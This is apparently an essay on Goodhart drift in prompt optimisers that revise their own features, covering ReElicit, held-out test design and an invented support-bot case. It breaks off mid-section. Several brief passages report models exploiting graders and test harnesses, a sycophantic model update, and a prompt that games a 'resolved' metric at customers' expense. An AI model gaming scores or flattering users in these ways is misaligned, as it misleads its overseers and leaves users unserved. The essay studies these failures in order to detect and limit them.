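# Goodhart drift in prompt optimisers that revise their own features: how it arises, how to detect it and how to limit it

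## What is being optimised, and three ways the score can mislead

A system prompt is the set of instructions that a language model receives before any user writes to it, such as to answer in numbered steps, turn down certain requests or recommend only one company's products. The same prompt precedes every conversation, so changing one sentence can alter a very large number of answers. Developers still write many of these prompts by hand, trying a version, reading some results and rewriting. A prompt optimiser is a program that automates this work by proposing prompts, scoring them and using the scores to propose better ones.

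Prompt optimisation usually involves two language models. The optimiser model writes candidate prompts, which control the behaviour of the target model. Before the run, the designers fix a scoring metric that turns the target model's results under each prompt into a single number, such as the percentage of exam questions it answered correctly. The metric is a proxy for the behaviour the designers want from the target model (the intended behaviour).

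Scoring one prompt can mean running the target model on several hundred questions, or running an experiment on a large population of users, so some optimisers try to predict which prompt is worth a trial. They describe each prompt by a few features, properties rated from 0 to 1, such as how explicitly the prompt asks for step-by-step reasoning. A surrogate, a statistical model fitted to the prompts already scored, predicts the score from those ratings. The optimiser picks a promising combination of ratings, and the optimiser model writes a prompt to match it. The features used in a given round make up the feature set.

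A few optimisers also revise the features. After each batch of scores, the optimiser model compares the prompts that did well with those that did badly and proposes a new feature set, a step known as re-elicitation. *Embedding by Elicitation* (Lin, Letham and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, ReElicit. The prompts and features change, but the metric stays fixed. Goodhart drift is the growing gap that can open between the score and the intended behaviour because the program is optimising the score. Re-elicitation looks for any property that predicts the score, whether for a good reason or a bad one.

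### Goodhart's law and its four variants

The name comes from the economist Charles Goodhart, who suggested at a 1975 Reserve Bank of Australia conference that a regularity found in economic statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He was talking about monetary targets, and Radix UK's *Goodhart's Law and the multiple covid cock-ups* reports that he called it a throwaway remark. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) traces the better-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", to a 1996 essay by Keith Hoskin.

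Neither wording explains why the collapse happens. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four mechanisms, which often occur together.

Regressional Goodhart occurs when selecting for a high score also selects for noise. If the measure equals the goal plus some random error, the highest scorer probably has both a high true value and a lucky error. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone. Height goes with ability, but imperfectly, so the tallest candidates are usually not the best. Similarly, if an optimiser scores thirty candidate prompts on the same 250 questions, the winner comes first partly because it is a good prompt and partly because those questions happened to suit it.

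When the true values and the errors are independent and both follow a normal distribution, the size of the disappointment has a formula, which Gao and colleagues derive:

expected true value = average true value + (score − average score) × Var(true) / (Var(true) + Var(noise))

Some illustrative numbers: let the prompts' true accuracies spread around 55% with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. A score on 250 questions then carries sampling noise of about 3.1 points, and the fraction comes to 0.29. A prompt that scores 6 points above the average is really better by about 1.7 points. (This overstates the problem somewhat, since all the prompts face the same questions and part of the luck cancels out.)

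In this formula the expected true value still rises with the score, so noise of this kind shrinks an improvement but never reverses it. Gao and colleagues, who worked with learned scoring models, saw true quality rise and then fall, and inferred that some other mechanism or a less well-behaved kind of noise must be involved. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the outcome depends on the tails of the discrepancy between measure and goal, meaning how often very large errors occur. They call the law weak where over-optimising the measure is useless for the goal and strong where it does harm. Long tails make the strong form more likely.

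Extremal Goodhart happens when optimisation goes beyond the range where an observed relationship holds. Suppose the first prompts ask for answers of one sentence to two paragraphs, and longer answers are better within that range. The optimiser then extrapolates and asks for two pages. Gao and colleagues also use answer length as their example, and report having seen optimised models write very long answers where a short one was preferable.

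Causal Goodhart arises from acting on something that accompanies success without causing it. For example, early prompts that gave the target model an expert role ("you are a senior accountant") might score well because they also contained worked examples. If the optimiser then puts the role into every new prompt but drops the worked examples, it gains nothing. A prompt optimiser is especially prone to this mistake because it writes new prompts rather than only choosing among old ones. Manheim and Garrabrant also list a cruder form, metric manipulation, in which someone sets the measure directly and leaves the goal untouched, like a teacher who changes the grades. A prompt does the same if it tells the target model to end every answer with a phrase the grading program looks for.

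Adversarial Goodhart needs a second party with its own goals. For example, a contractor paid for each point of improvement in the metric might supply prompts that raise it by any means available. The second party could in principle be a model. Gao and colleagues thought the models they used in 2022 were too weak for such strategies, but Lambert's *Lecture 9*, from a course on training language models with human feedback, describes current models exploiting graders and test harnesses instead of solving the task. A prompt optimiser can still drift a long way without an adversary. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) points out that an optimiser can exploit a scorer's weakness without representing it, by keeping whatever scores well.

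### The three gaps

For someone who has to run an optimiser it helps to divide the problem differently, by the place where the error enters, because each place calls for its own check. Four quantities describe any prompt in a run. The surrogate supplies a predicted score. The trial supplies a measured score, which is the metric computed on the particular items used in the run. Behind the measured score stands the metric's value on all possible items, meaning the average the prompt would get if it faced every question or customer of the kind it is meant for. Last comes the intended value, which is how far the target model does what the designers want, expressed on the same scale. Then:

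predicted score − intended value
= (predicted score − measured score)
\+ (measured score − metric's value on all possible items)
\+ (metric's value on all possible items − intended value)

The equation holds because the middle quantities cancel. Feature error is the difference between the predicted and measured scores, which arises when the features, or the surrogate built on them, describe the prompt badly. Item overfitting is the difference between the score on the run's items and the score on all items. Metric error is the difference between a perfectly measured metric and what the metric stands for.

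Item overfitting averages out to zero for a prompt that someone wrote without knowledge of the items, because good and bad luck are equally likely. It becomes positive on average once an optimiser has used the scores on those items to decide which prompts to keep and what to write next.

Metric error corresponds to what Wahi calls the proxy gap, the expected proxy reward minus the expected intended reward. Wahi warns that the subtraction is meaningful only if both rewards are on the same scale, which takes some work to arrange for "customer satisfaction" or "helpfulness". Wahi also warns that a constant gap is harmless, since the best prompt still ranks first if the metric scores every prompt ten points too high. The useful figure is therefore the change in the gap since the starting prompt.

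The four variants do not map one to one onto the three gaps. Luck with a small set of questions appears as item overfitting. Extremal and causal failures can arise from the features, when the surrogate mispredicts the score of an unusual prompt, or from the metric, when the surrogate predicts the score correctly but the score does not reflect the behaviour.

People most often confuse item overfitting with metric error, but Lambert distinguishes them clearly. In overfitting, performance improves on the training items and gets worse on others, with both scores measuring the same task. In over-optimisation of a flawed metric, the system improves on the proxy, even on fresh validation data, but those gains no longer carry over to the goal. Gao and colleagues use the terms slightly differently, treating overfitting as a special case of Goodhart's law in which the proxy is the score on a finite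 sample. Under either definition, adding items reduces overfitting but does not correct metric error, because it only makes the estimate of the proxy more precise.

Lambert's main case of over-optimisation is an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update on April 25, 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later because the model agreed with nearly anything users told it. The update had done well on offline benchmarks, and users in a comparison trial had preferred it to the old version. Some expert testers thought the model "felt off", but OpenAI had no evaluation that tracked flattery. The update changed the model's weights rather than a prompt, but adding any number of benchmark questions of the same kind would not have caught the problem.

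### Which gaps the loop corrects

Feature error shows up during a normal run. If the surrogate predicts 70 and the trial gives 61, the next fit adjusts for the miss. If the features are poor, re-elicitation can replace them. Both corrections make the predictions more trustworthy as predictions of the measured score.

But the measured score depends partly on the luck of which items were chosen and on the faults of the metric. A new feature that captures either will predict the score well and so pass the loop's test for features. Repeating a trial does not average out the luck if the setup is deterministic. Lin and colleagues scored every prompt on a fixed set of 250 or 500 questions, with the target model always choosing its most likely next word, so a second trial of the same prompt should return much the same score. Asking for better features does not help much either. ReElicit's instructions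 tell the optimiser model to look for properties that cause good performance and to avoid ones that merely go along with it, but performance there means the measured score. Lin and colleagues themselves warn that their method could over-optimise a badly specified metric at the expense of unmeasured safety or fairness constraints.

Detecting item overfitting requires a held-out set of items that the designers keep away from the optimiser and use only to check its results. If a prompt scores 80 on the run's items and 72 on the held-out ones, most of the difference is probably overfitting. But both scores come from the same metric. Wahi notes that new inputs marked by the same biased judge can reveal memorised cases but will miss a shortcut that works on that judge everywhere. Detecting metric error requires other evidence about the intended behaviour, such as expert review or independently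 written tests, and that evidence will have its own faults.

### An invented example

The following case and its numbers are invented. A software company runs a chat assistant for customer support and wants it to solve customers' problems. The company scores the assistant by the share of chats marked resolved. A chat is marked resolved if the customer asks for no further help after the last answer.

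Intercom counts resolutions in much this way for its support assistant, Fin, and charges $0.99 for each. Sher explains in *Fin AI Agent outcomes* that a customer who leaves without requesting more help counts as an "assumed resolution", even if the customer is frustrated. If Fin detects the frustration, it hands the chat to a person without charge. Intercom also cancels the charge if the customer later returns to the same conversation, but the charge stands if the customer sends an email three days later instead, as a user of Intercom's forum observed in *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel* (2026). Intercom uses this count for billing, but a team could easily adopt it as an optimiser's target.

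At the invented company, the optimiser tests each prompt on 200 customer problems, with a second language model playing the customer. Another 400 problems form the held-out set. Every problem has a known fix, so staff can read the held-out chats afterwards and judge whether the assistant solved it. The table shows percentages for the best prompt of each round. We use the held-out score as an estimate of the metric's value on all possible items.

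| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading feature | gives clear steps | closes confidently | discourages follow-up |
| Predicted score | 66 | 73 | 83 |
| Measured score | 62 | 71 | 82 |
| Held-out score | 61 | 67 | 76 |
| Problems really solved | 58 | 57 | 49 |
| Feature error | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Item overfitting | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| Metric error | 3 | 10 | 27 |

In round 1 the optimiser model finds that prompts asking for numbered steps score higher, which is sensible. The top-scoring prompts in the next batch also tell the assistant to finish on a confident line ("That will fix it"), so confidence becomes a feature. By round 3 the best of these confident prompts have the assistant treat the matter as closed, and the optimiser model now describes their shared feature as discouraging follow-up. Each redefinition accurately describes what raises the score. Customers who hear that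 the matter is closed do ask fewer questions, so the final feature even meets the requirement that a feature cause the metric to improve. In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, this is metric manipulation.

From inside the loop, the results look good. The measured score has risen by 20 points, and the surrogate's prediction error has fallen from 4 points to 1. Only 15 of the 20 points carry over to new problems in the held-out set, but that still looks like solid progress. The gap is weak evidence of a problem, because with 200 and 400 items the 6-point difference in round 3 has a standard error of about 3.5 points and could be due to chance.

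By the staff's reading, the assistant solved 196 problems in the 400 held-out chats from round 3, but the metric counted 304 of those chats as resolved. At least 108 customers therefore left with an unsolved problem that the metric had recorded as resolved. The optimisation made little difference to customers between rounds 1 and 2, and after that it harmed them. The round 1 prompt served customers best, yet it has the lowest measured and held-out scores.

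## How the optimiser defines, tests and replaces its features

In the invented support case, the leading feature drifted from "gives clear steps" to "discourages follow-up" within three rounds. Whether a real optimiser can drift this way depends on where its features come from, how it chooses between them and which of its steps have access to the scores. Lin and colleagues at Meta published these details for ReElicit, including the wording of the requests sent to the optimiser model.

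ReElicit uses Bayesian optimisation, a family of methods for problems where each trial is slow or costly. As Frazier (2018) explains in *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization*, such a method also estimates how uncertain its surrogate is, and uses both the predictions and their uncertainty to choose the next trial. It works best when fewer than 20 numbers describe a candidate. A prompt is a text of any length, so it first needs a short numerical description. Standard text embeddings turn a text into thousands of numbers, far too many for a surrogate trained on a few dozen scores. Turning a promising list of numbers back into a prompt also takes a specially trained decoder. Two or three named features avoid both problems, because a language model can rate a prompt on them and write a prompt to match given ratings.

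### One run, step by step

The optimiser model, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, writes five varied seed prompts from a short description of the task. Five rounds follow, each adding five prompts, so a run tests 30 in total. Each prompt's score is the accuracy of the target model, the smaller Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The optimiser model is never shown which questions the target model got wrong.

Each round starts with five parallel requests for a feature set. Each request contains scored prompts, marked as top or bottom performers, and instructs the optimiser model to list what separates the two groups before it defines any features. Once the history exceeds twelve prompts, the model gets a sample of twelve that includes high and low scorers. Every feature needs a name, a description of what 0 and 1 mean, and a reason it would cause the score to change. The features in a set should be independent, so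 that a prompt could be high on one and low on another. The instructions recommend one or two features when there are ten prompts or fewer. In practice, the selected sets usually held two or three.

From the second round on, the request also lists the current features, and the model must make at least one meaningful change to them, even if they need none. It can add a feature, remove one or redefine one in substance, but renaming does not count.

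The wording of such requests can matter a good deal. *Elicitation Matters* (2026) examines a related setup in which a language model serves as the surrogate, and finds that a correct hint about the problem's structure improves the model's predictions, while a wrong one can introduce systematic errors. Editing ReElicit's instructions therefore probably changes the search too.

Next, the optimiser model rates every scored prompt on every proposed feature. The rating request leaves out the scores, so the model cannot use them to give high ratings to the prompts that did well. This protection is only partial, because the feature definitions come from an earlier request that did include the scores. If a definition quotes a phrase from the best prompts, the model can rate those prompts highly just by spotting the phrase.

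ReElicit then chooses between the feature sets by cross-validation, a way of estimating how well a model predicts data it was not fitted to. The program hides one prompt's score, fits the surrogate to the others, predicts the hidden score and squares the miss. It repeats this for each prompt and averages the squares. From ten prompts upwards it splits them into ten groups and hides a group at a time. The set with the lowest average error wins. (The hidden scores are not entirely new, since the optimiser model may have had them in front of it when it defined the features.)

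The current feature set, or incumbent, also competes, after the model has re-rated the enlarged history on it. This lets good features survive but gives them little protection, because the incumbent faces five challengers and gets no margin in its favour. As a rough calculation, suppose all six sets are equally good and their errors differ only by chance. The incumbent then wins one round in six, and the first feature set lasts through all four later rounds in about one run in 1,300. A change of features is therefore poor evidence that the old ones were wrong.

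After the features are chosen, ReElicit fits a Gaussian process, a surrogate model that predicts the score for any combination of ratings, with a margin of uncertainty. The model assumes that prompts with similar ratings get similar scores. Its predictions are fairly certain close to a scored prompt, but far from all scored prompts they return towards the average and the uncertainty grows. The model also estimates how quickly the score changes along each feature. It is fitted to five scores in the first round and 25 in the last.

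An acquisition function turns the predictions and uncertainties into a choice of what to try next. ReElicit uses a version of expected improvement, the average amount by which a new trial should beat the best score so far, counting a failure to beat it as zero. *Constrained Bayesian Optimization with Noisy Experiments* (2017) gives the formula for a quantity to be made small. For a score to be made large it becomes:

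expected improvement = (μ − best) × Φ(z) + σ × φ(z), with z = (μ − best) / σ

Here μ is the predicted score, σ is its uncertainty as a standard deviation, and Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution and density of the standard normal curve. If the best score so far is 70, a combination with a predicted score of 71 and an uncertainty of 1 has an expected improvement of 1.1 points. One with a predicted score of 69 and an uncertainty of 5 has an expected improvement of 1.5 points, so the optimiser tries that one despite its lower predicted score. Favouring uncertain combinations makes the search efficient, but it also takes the optimiser to ratings far from those of any scored prompt, where extremal Goodhart becomes a risk. ReElicit's version picks five combinations together and allows for noise in the best score so far. It cannot distinguish a feature's real effect from luck shared by prompts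 with similar ratings.

Each chosen combination is only a list of target ratings, such as 0.85 for step-by-step guidance. For each one, the optimiser model writes five drafts, rates them and keeps the one closest to the targets. It then makes up to five revisions, using a list of the gaps between target and actual ratings, largest first. A revision replaces the draft only if it comes closer to the targets. The target model then runs with each of the five finished prompts, and ReElicit adds their scores to the history. After the last round, it returns the prompt with the highest measured score of the 30.

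### Scores also reach the prompt text directly

In this design, the features are supposed to carry what the scores teach. But the scores also have a more direct route into the prompts, as the list of what each request contains makes clear:

| Request to the optimiser model | Earlier prompts | Their scores | Features | Target ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Define features | yes | yes | current set, from round 2 | no |
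| Rate prompts | yes | no | yes | no |
| Draft a new prompt | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Revise the draft | yes | yes | yes | yes |

In an appendix, Lin and colleagues say that only the request for feature definitions includes scores. Their table of information access contradicts this, as does the drafting request, which contains earlier prompts with their scores and an instruction to combine the best patterns of the top ones while matching the target ratings. The evidence is mixed on whether the revision request includes scores. The table lists scores for that step and the request has an optional slot for scored examples, but the published pseudocode passes no scored examples to it.

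A phrase can therefore spread from one batch to the next without any feature describing it. In the support example, suppose two high-scoring prompts have the assistant finish with "That will fix it". The optimiser model could copy that line into every new draft while adjusting the drafts to meet the target for clear steps. The ratings would match the target, but the surrogate's estimate of the effect of "clear steps" would include whatever the copied line added to the score, which is another case of causal Goodhart. An audit of the feature definitions alone would miss both the copied line and the error in the estimate.

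The simplest way to close the route is to remove the scores and the top and bottom labels from the drafting and revising requests. How much this would reduce performance is unknown, because none of the four ablations (reruns with one component removed or changed) makes this change.

### Results on ten tasks

Lin and colleagues compared ReElicit with four other ways of searching for prompts, giving each method the same seed prompts and 30 trials. The APE baseline writes new prompts from the task description alone. OPRO, which Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, gives the model earlier prompts with their scores and instructs it to write better ones. PromptBreeder mutates and combines high-scoring prompts. The TextGrad baseline has the model criticise the best prompt so far and then write variants. The table gives the accuracy of each method's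 best prompt, in percent, averaged over 30 runs.

| Task | ReElicit | Best of the four baselines |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 83.3 | 83.3 (PromptBreeder) |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 57.1 | 59.5 (APE) |
| Boolean expressions | 76.8 | 71.9 (APE) |
| Ambiguous pronouns | 55.1 | 53.2 (TextGrad) |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 20.4 | 20.5 (OPRO) |
| Penguins in a table | 44.1 | 43.9 (OPRO) |
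| Causal judgement | 58.4 | 57.1 (OPRO) |
| Formal fallacies | 58.1 | 58.2 (OPRO) |
| Sarcasm | 55.1 | 55.4 (TextGrad) |
| Adjective order | 79.6 | 80.2 (PromptBreeder) |

ReElicit has the highest average, or ties for it, on five of the ten tasks, and is not significantly behind the leader on the other five. It is also the most consistent method. Among paired runs that start from the same prompts, it matches or beats each rival in 78% to 85% of cases, or 81% on average.

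The margins are small, though. Averaged over the ten tasks, ReElicit reaches 58.8%, APE 57.3%, OPRO 56.8%, TextGrad 55.1% and PromptBreeder 54.0%. Boolean expressions account for a third of ReElicit's lead over APE. Second place is a respectable result for APE, which learns nothing from its trials and simply keeps the best of 30 prompts. TextGrad ran without the criticism of individual answers that it normally uses.

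These scores also come from the same questions the optimiser was trying to improve on, with no separate test set. The confidence intervals account for variation between runs but not for the choice of questions, so a different sample of 250 could plausibly reorder some of the closer results.

The comparison holds only the number of target-model trials equal. Based on the published settings, ReElicit can make up to about 580 calls to the optimiser model in a run, against half a dozen for OPRO. That is still a small number compared with the 7,500 or 15,000 answers that the target model has to produce, and the extra calls matter even less if each trial is an experiment on real users.

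The ablations suggest that each part contributes modestly. Skipping the revisions lowered the final score by 0.9 percentage points on average, and choosing target ratings at random instead of by the acquisition function lowered it by 0.7. Freezing the first feature set had a smaller effect that was not statistically significant. The version with random targets still gave the drafting step its scored examples, which may partly explain why it did so well.

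### How much the features change between rounds

Lin and colleagues had the optimiser model rate the same prompts three times on the same definitions, because changes in the features would mean little if the ratings were erratic. Fewer than 4% of the ratings had a standard deviation above 0.05, and only 0.7% exceeded 0.1. The model therefore applies a given definition consistently, though its ratings can still be wrong.

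To compare the selected features of neighbouring rounds, they used a similarity measure called linear centred kernel alignment. For each feature set, it records how alike every pair of prompts is, and then measures how well the two patterns agree. A value of 1 means that both sets arrange the prompts in the same way, whatever the features are called, and unrelated sets come out near 0 if there are enough prompts. The average was 0.81. (The 81% average for matching or beating rivals is a coincidence.)

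A value of 0.81 is high, and Lin and colleagues reasonably call the adaptation conservative, but several changes of this size can add up to a large one. If each set has only one feature, the measure is the square of the ordinary correlation, so 0.81 corresponds to a correlation of 0.9 between the old feature and the new one. Five rounds allow four such changes. The last feature would still correlate with the first at about 0.66 if each change went in an unrelated direction, but the correlation could fall to zero or slightly below it if they all went the same way. In Goodhart drift, the changes may well go the same way, because the same metric rewards each of them.

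The average also doesn't show how the changes are spread across rounds. A run that keeps its features for three rounds and then replaces them all could have much the same average as one that changes them a little every round. Early comparisons also use very few prompts, so two unrelated features rated on five prompts would score about 0.25 by chance. An operator should therefore compare each round's features with those of both the first round and the previous round.

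### What Theorem 1 guarantees

Lin and colleagues also prove a result about how much imperfect features can cost. They imagine an ideal set of features, on which prompts with similar ratings always have similar scores, and ask what happens when the optimiser works with something else. For a finite collection of possible prompts, the ingredients are:

- f(x), the score of prompt x, with x\* the prompt that has the highest score and x_t the prompt the search settles on in round t;
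- η_t (eta), the largest distance between any prompt's ratings on the features in use and its ratings on the ideal features;
- B, a limit on how complicated the score is as a function of the ideal ratings, and L, a limit on how fast the surrogate's internal description of a prompt changes as its ratings change (multiplied together, they cap the change in score per unit of distance);
- f_t, the best approximation to f that the features in use allow, within the limit B;
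- δ (delta), the most by which x_t falls short of the best prompt when f_t is the judge.

Theorem 1 is then:

f(x\*) − f(x_t) ≤ δ + 2BLη_t

The approximation f_t is off by at most BLη_t. It can score the best prompt too low by that much and the chosen prompt too high by the same amount, which explains the factor of 2 in the bound. The search adds a shortfall of at most δ. For example, if δ is 2 points, BL is 40 points per unit of distance and η_t is 0.1, the chosen prompt scores at most 10 points below the best one.

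Nobody can calculate this bound for a real run, because η_t refers to ideal features that nobody knows. The proof also takes δ as given and does not show that a surrogate fitted to 25 scores or fewer will have a small δ. Lin and colleagues suggest that re-elicitation lowers η_t as scores accumulate, which is a plausible interpretation but not part of the theorem.

The bound is useful only if small changes in a prompt make small changes in its score, since otherwise B has to be enormous. The evidence is mixed. Yang and colleagues found that PaLM 2-L, an older Google model, scored 71.8% on school mathematics with "Let's think step by step" and 60.5% with "Let's solve the problem together", but only 49.4% with "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step", which combines the two. In *SAGE*, Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly prompts' scores stop being similar as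 the prompts move apart in meaning. On two of their three tasks the similarity disappeared within a short distance, while on the third, labelling financial terms, it lasted about four times as far. They measured distance with a general-purpose text embedding, so scores could still change more smoothly when distance is measured with well-chosen features.

The more important limitation for Goodhart drift is that f is the score, so the theorem bounds the distance from the best score and does not cover the intended behaviour. In the experiments, f is the measured score, which partly depends on luck with the questions. Even if the features were perfect and the search flawless, so that η_t and δ were both zero, the theorem would guarantee only that the optimiser finds the prompt with the highest measured score. Among the three prompts in the support example, that would be the one from round 3,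 which served customers worst.

### Fixed features, no features, and features for a classifier

An optimiser can use features without revising them. In *A Sequential Optimal Learning Approach to Automated Prompt Engineering in Large Language Models*, Wang, Moazeni and Klabjan (2025) chose five features by hand before the search began. Their system asks a language model to write an instruction for a task, and the features are the settings of that request: one of four templates, one of 20 sets of worked examples, one of nine pairs of roles (such as professor and PhD student), one of 19 style descriptions (one of them blank), and whether to paraphrase the result. These settings give 27,360 combinations. A Bayesian regression estimates the effect of each setting, and an acquisition function called the knowledge gradient picks the trial that should most improve the estimate of the best combination.

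After 30 trials on 13 tasks with GPT-3.5, their method averaged 62.8% on separate test questions, against 59.0% for EvoPrompt, an evolutionary optimiser without such features. This shows that a search can do well without redefining its features. It does not show that fixed features beat revised ones, since nobody has compared this system with ReElicit on the same tasks. Because the settings are exact, no model has to rate them, and no definition can shift to fit a lucky batch. Chance variation can still appear as an effect in the regression, and the final prompt is still the one with the highest validation score. The search also cannot discover a property that the designers did not think of.

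OPRO has no explicit features. At each step in the original 2023 version, the optimiser model receives a few sample problems and the 20 best instructions so far, sorted from worst to best with their scores. It then writes eight new instructions. Any explanation of why some instructions do better stays implicit in the model. ReElicit's drafting request works in much the same way, but adds target ratings.

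*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) also does without features, but it gives the optimiser model much richer information than a score. It splits the training items into a feedback set and a selection set. At each step, it picks a prompt from its pool, runs it on a few feedback items and collects the full record, including the model's reasoning and any error messages. The optimiser model uses this record to work out what went wrong and rewrite the prompt. If the new version does better on the same few items, it joins the pool and runs on the whole selection set. To choose the next prompt to revise, GEPA takes the prompts with the top score on at least one selection item, drops those that another prompt dominates, and favours the ones that lead on the most items. This preserves different strategies, and in tests on four tasks it gave about twice the gain of always revising the best prompt.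 At the end, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average on the selection set.

With GPT-4.1 Mini, GEPA raised the average test score on six benchmarks from 53.0% to 65.2%. Newer methods have overtaken it on some tasks. On a financial formula benchmark, Zhu and colleagues report 71.5% for GEPA and 85.5% for a fairly simple search that works from summaries of past errors. Separating feedback from selection is a useful safeguard, but prompts are still kept or dropped based on their selection-set scores, so the set gradually loses its value as a test. GEPA also produces only prompts, with no list of features to inspect.

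Agrawal and colleagues also rewarded GEPA for finding prompts that lowered accuracy without contradicting the task. The resulting prompt added irrelevant facts about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins, and GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on competition mathematics fell from 76% to 10%. Most answers ended with a literal placeholder instead of a number. Ratings for clear steps or explicit reasoning would be almost the same for that prompt and the original, so a sensible feature set can entirely miss something that has a large effect on the score.

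The method most similar to re-elicitation comes from classification. *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification* (Butler, Afolabi and Kozodoi, 2026) describes a system in which a language model writes ten yes-or-no features of a text, such as whether it contains sports terms. The model checks each text for these features, and a simple regression predicts the text's category from the answers. After each round, the model is shown which texts the regression got wrong and which features it could do without. The model then keeps the strongest features and proposes replacements for the rest. The new set replaces the old one only if it has higher cross-validated accuracy. This system compares the old set with one new set at a time, whereas ReElicit compares its incumbent with more than one.

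On test data, the revised features beat the first set by 6.3 percentage points at recognising emotions and by 3.7 at predicting credit risk. They did 1.4 points worse on news topics, where the first set already worked well. Each of the three splits had only about 100 test texts, so the smaller differences could be noise.

This is encouraging for the idea of revising features, but Butler and colleagues had an easier problem in two ways. They had 400 labelled training texts per task, while ReElicit has at most 25 scored prompts. Their features also only have to predict, and nobody writes new texts to score highly on them, so a feature that merely correlates with the right answer can remain useful. A prompt optimiser uses its features to write new prompts, so causal Goodhart can make such a feature useless.

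Even with those advantages, cross-validation overestimated the improvement. On the emotion task, the first accepted revision raised cross-validated accuracy by 10 to 12 points, but the final gain on the test texts was only 6.3 points.

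## Before the run: setting aside test items the optimiser never sees

Butler and colleagues could tell that cross-validation had been too optimistic only because they had kept some texts out of the process altogether. Lin and colleagues held out no questions, so their results can't be used to separate a winning prompt's quality from its luck.

The usual remedy is to divide the items into three sets before the run. The optimiser model learns from the feedback set, where it may read the questions, the target model's answers and any comments from the grader. The validation set is for choosing between candidate prompts. The designers keep the held-out set out of the run, then use it at the end to score the starting prompt and the winning prompt. They should do this only once, because repeated checks turn the held-out set into another validation set.

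Feedback items are useless as a test because the optimiser model can write their answers, or rules that fit only those items, into the prompt. Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, measured how much this can inflate a score. Their optimiser revised a prompt for deciding whether a courtroom statement counts as hearsay under US law. The starting prompt got 68.8% of 64 test items right. The final prompt got 73.4% when the optimiser had no access to those items and 95.3% when they served as feedback. This was a single run with an early version of their system, but the difference is too large to put down to chance. Mitra and Mahmud also point out that Trace2Policy, another published system, used errors from the held-out items in its first round of refinement.

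Validation items are safer if the optimiser model never reads them, but choosing the top scorer still favours prompts that did well by chance. An optimiser like ReElicit, which works from scores alone, can therefore benefit from three sets too. It could run all 30 prompts on one set of 250 questions, choose between the best five on a second set of 250, and compare the winner with the starting prompt on 500 more. The second step adds 1,250 answers to the 7,500 the target model already has to produce, and the final test adds 1,000. If each trial is an experiment on real users, the held-out set is a new group of users who get either the old prompt or the winner.

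### How much luck the best of thirty prompts has

A simple calculation (ours, not Lin and colleagues') shows the size of the selection effect. Suppose that 30 prompts are all worthless, so the target model guesses on 250 two-choice questions whichever prompt it has. Every prompt has a true accuracy of 0.5, and its score has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 250) = 0.032. The highest of 30 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.04 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest-scoring prompt should score about 0.5 + 2.04 × 0.032 = 0.565.

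On the sarcasm task, where the target model has to say which of two statements is sarcastic, ReElicit's best prompt out of 30 averaged 0.551. Picking the best of 30 prompts could produce a score like this even if the model were only guessing. Lin and colleagues give 250 questions for this task, but *Lion* (2023), a paper on training small models to imitate larger ones, lists only 178 in the public version. If the test had only 178 questions, guessing should give a slightly higher best score out of 30 prompts, about 0.577.

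The true inflation is smaller than this because the prompts all control the same target model, which tends to get the same questions right or wrong whichever prompt it is given. If the scores of any two prompts have a correlation of r, the expected inflation is multiplied by √(1 − r). With a correlation of 0.5, the best of 30 prompts that perform at chance should score 0.546 on 250 questions, just below ReElicit's result. Lin and colleagues do not publish the correlations, so we cannot tell from the sarcasm score whether the winning prompts helped.

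The table gives the expected inflation in percentage points for other run sizes, again with independent guessing on two-choice questions.

| Prompts tried | 50 items | 250 items | 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8.2 | 3.7 | 1.8 |
| 30 | 14.4 | 6.5 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 17.7 | 7.9 | 4.0 |

Trying more prompts adds little to the score's inflation. Going from 30 prompts to 100 raises the inflation by less than a quarter, while using four times as many test items halves it. An operator who wants a trustworthy score should usually spend a fixed budget on more items.

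Comparisons between methods may still be valid despite this problem. Each of the five methods chose its best prompt from 30 on the same questions, so luck inflated their scores by similar amounts, and much of that inflation cancels when one score is subtracted from another. The cancellation is imperfect because a method that tries more varied prompts has less correlated scores, so it can gain more from luck. ReElicit's lead of 4.9 points over APE on Boolean expressions is probably real, because the total expected inflation at that accuracy is at most 5.6 points and APE's score was inflated too. Leads of one or two points are much less certain.

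### Why to separate whole topics

Assigning items individually at random can leave near-copies on both sides of the split. If a software company has 40 chats about the same failed password reset, a random split will put some in each set. A prompt that contains the fix for that fault will then do well on the held-out chats, but that result is weak evidence of how the assistant will handle a new fault.

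The solution is to assign each group of related items as a whole to one set. Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026) wrote the tasks for *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* from news articles and put all questions from one article into the same set. They filled the held-out set first, then the validation set, then the feedback set. The right way to group items depends on what will be new when the prompt is in use. Items for a support assistant might be grouped by type of fault, and items for a contract reader by the law firm whose template the contract follows.

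To check what they would have found with shared topics, Lumer and colleagues also wrote 96 new questions about the articles behind the feedback tasks and scored the finished prompt on them. It beat the starting prompt by 0.112 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.079 on separate topics. A larger gain on shared topics is expected, but with 96 questions the difference is only about one standard error. Separating topics takes almost no extra work, so it is worth doing even if the usual benefit is modest.

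### A research agent tested on 254 new topics

The study by Lumer and colleagues is the most thorough held-out test of a prompt optimiser so far. Their agent answers questions by searching a fixed collection of news articles and writing a report with citations. It has two system prompts, one for a model that plans the report and one for a model that searches. The optimiser was GEPA, which rewrites prompts after reading full records of the agent's work.

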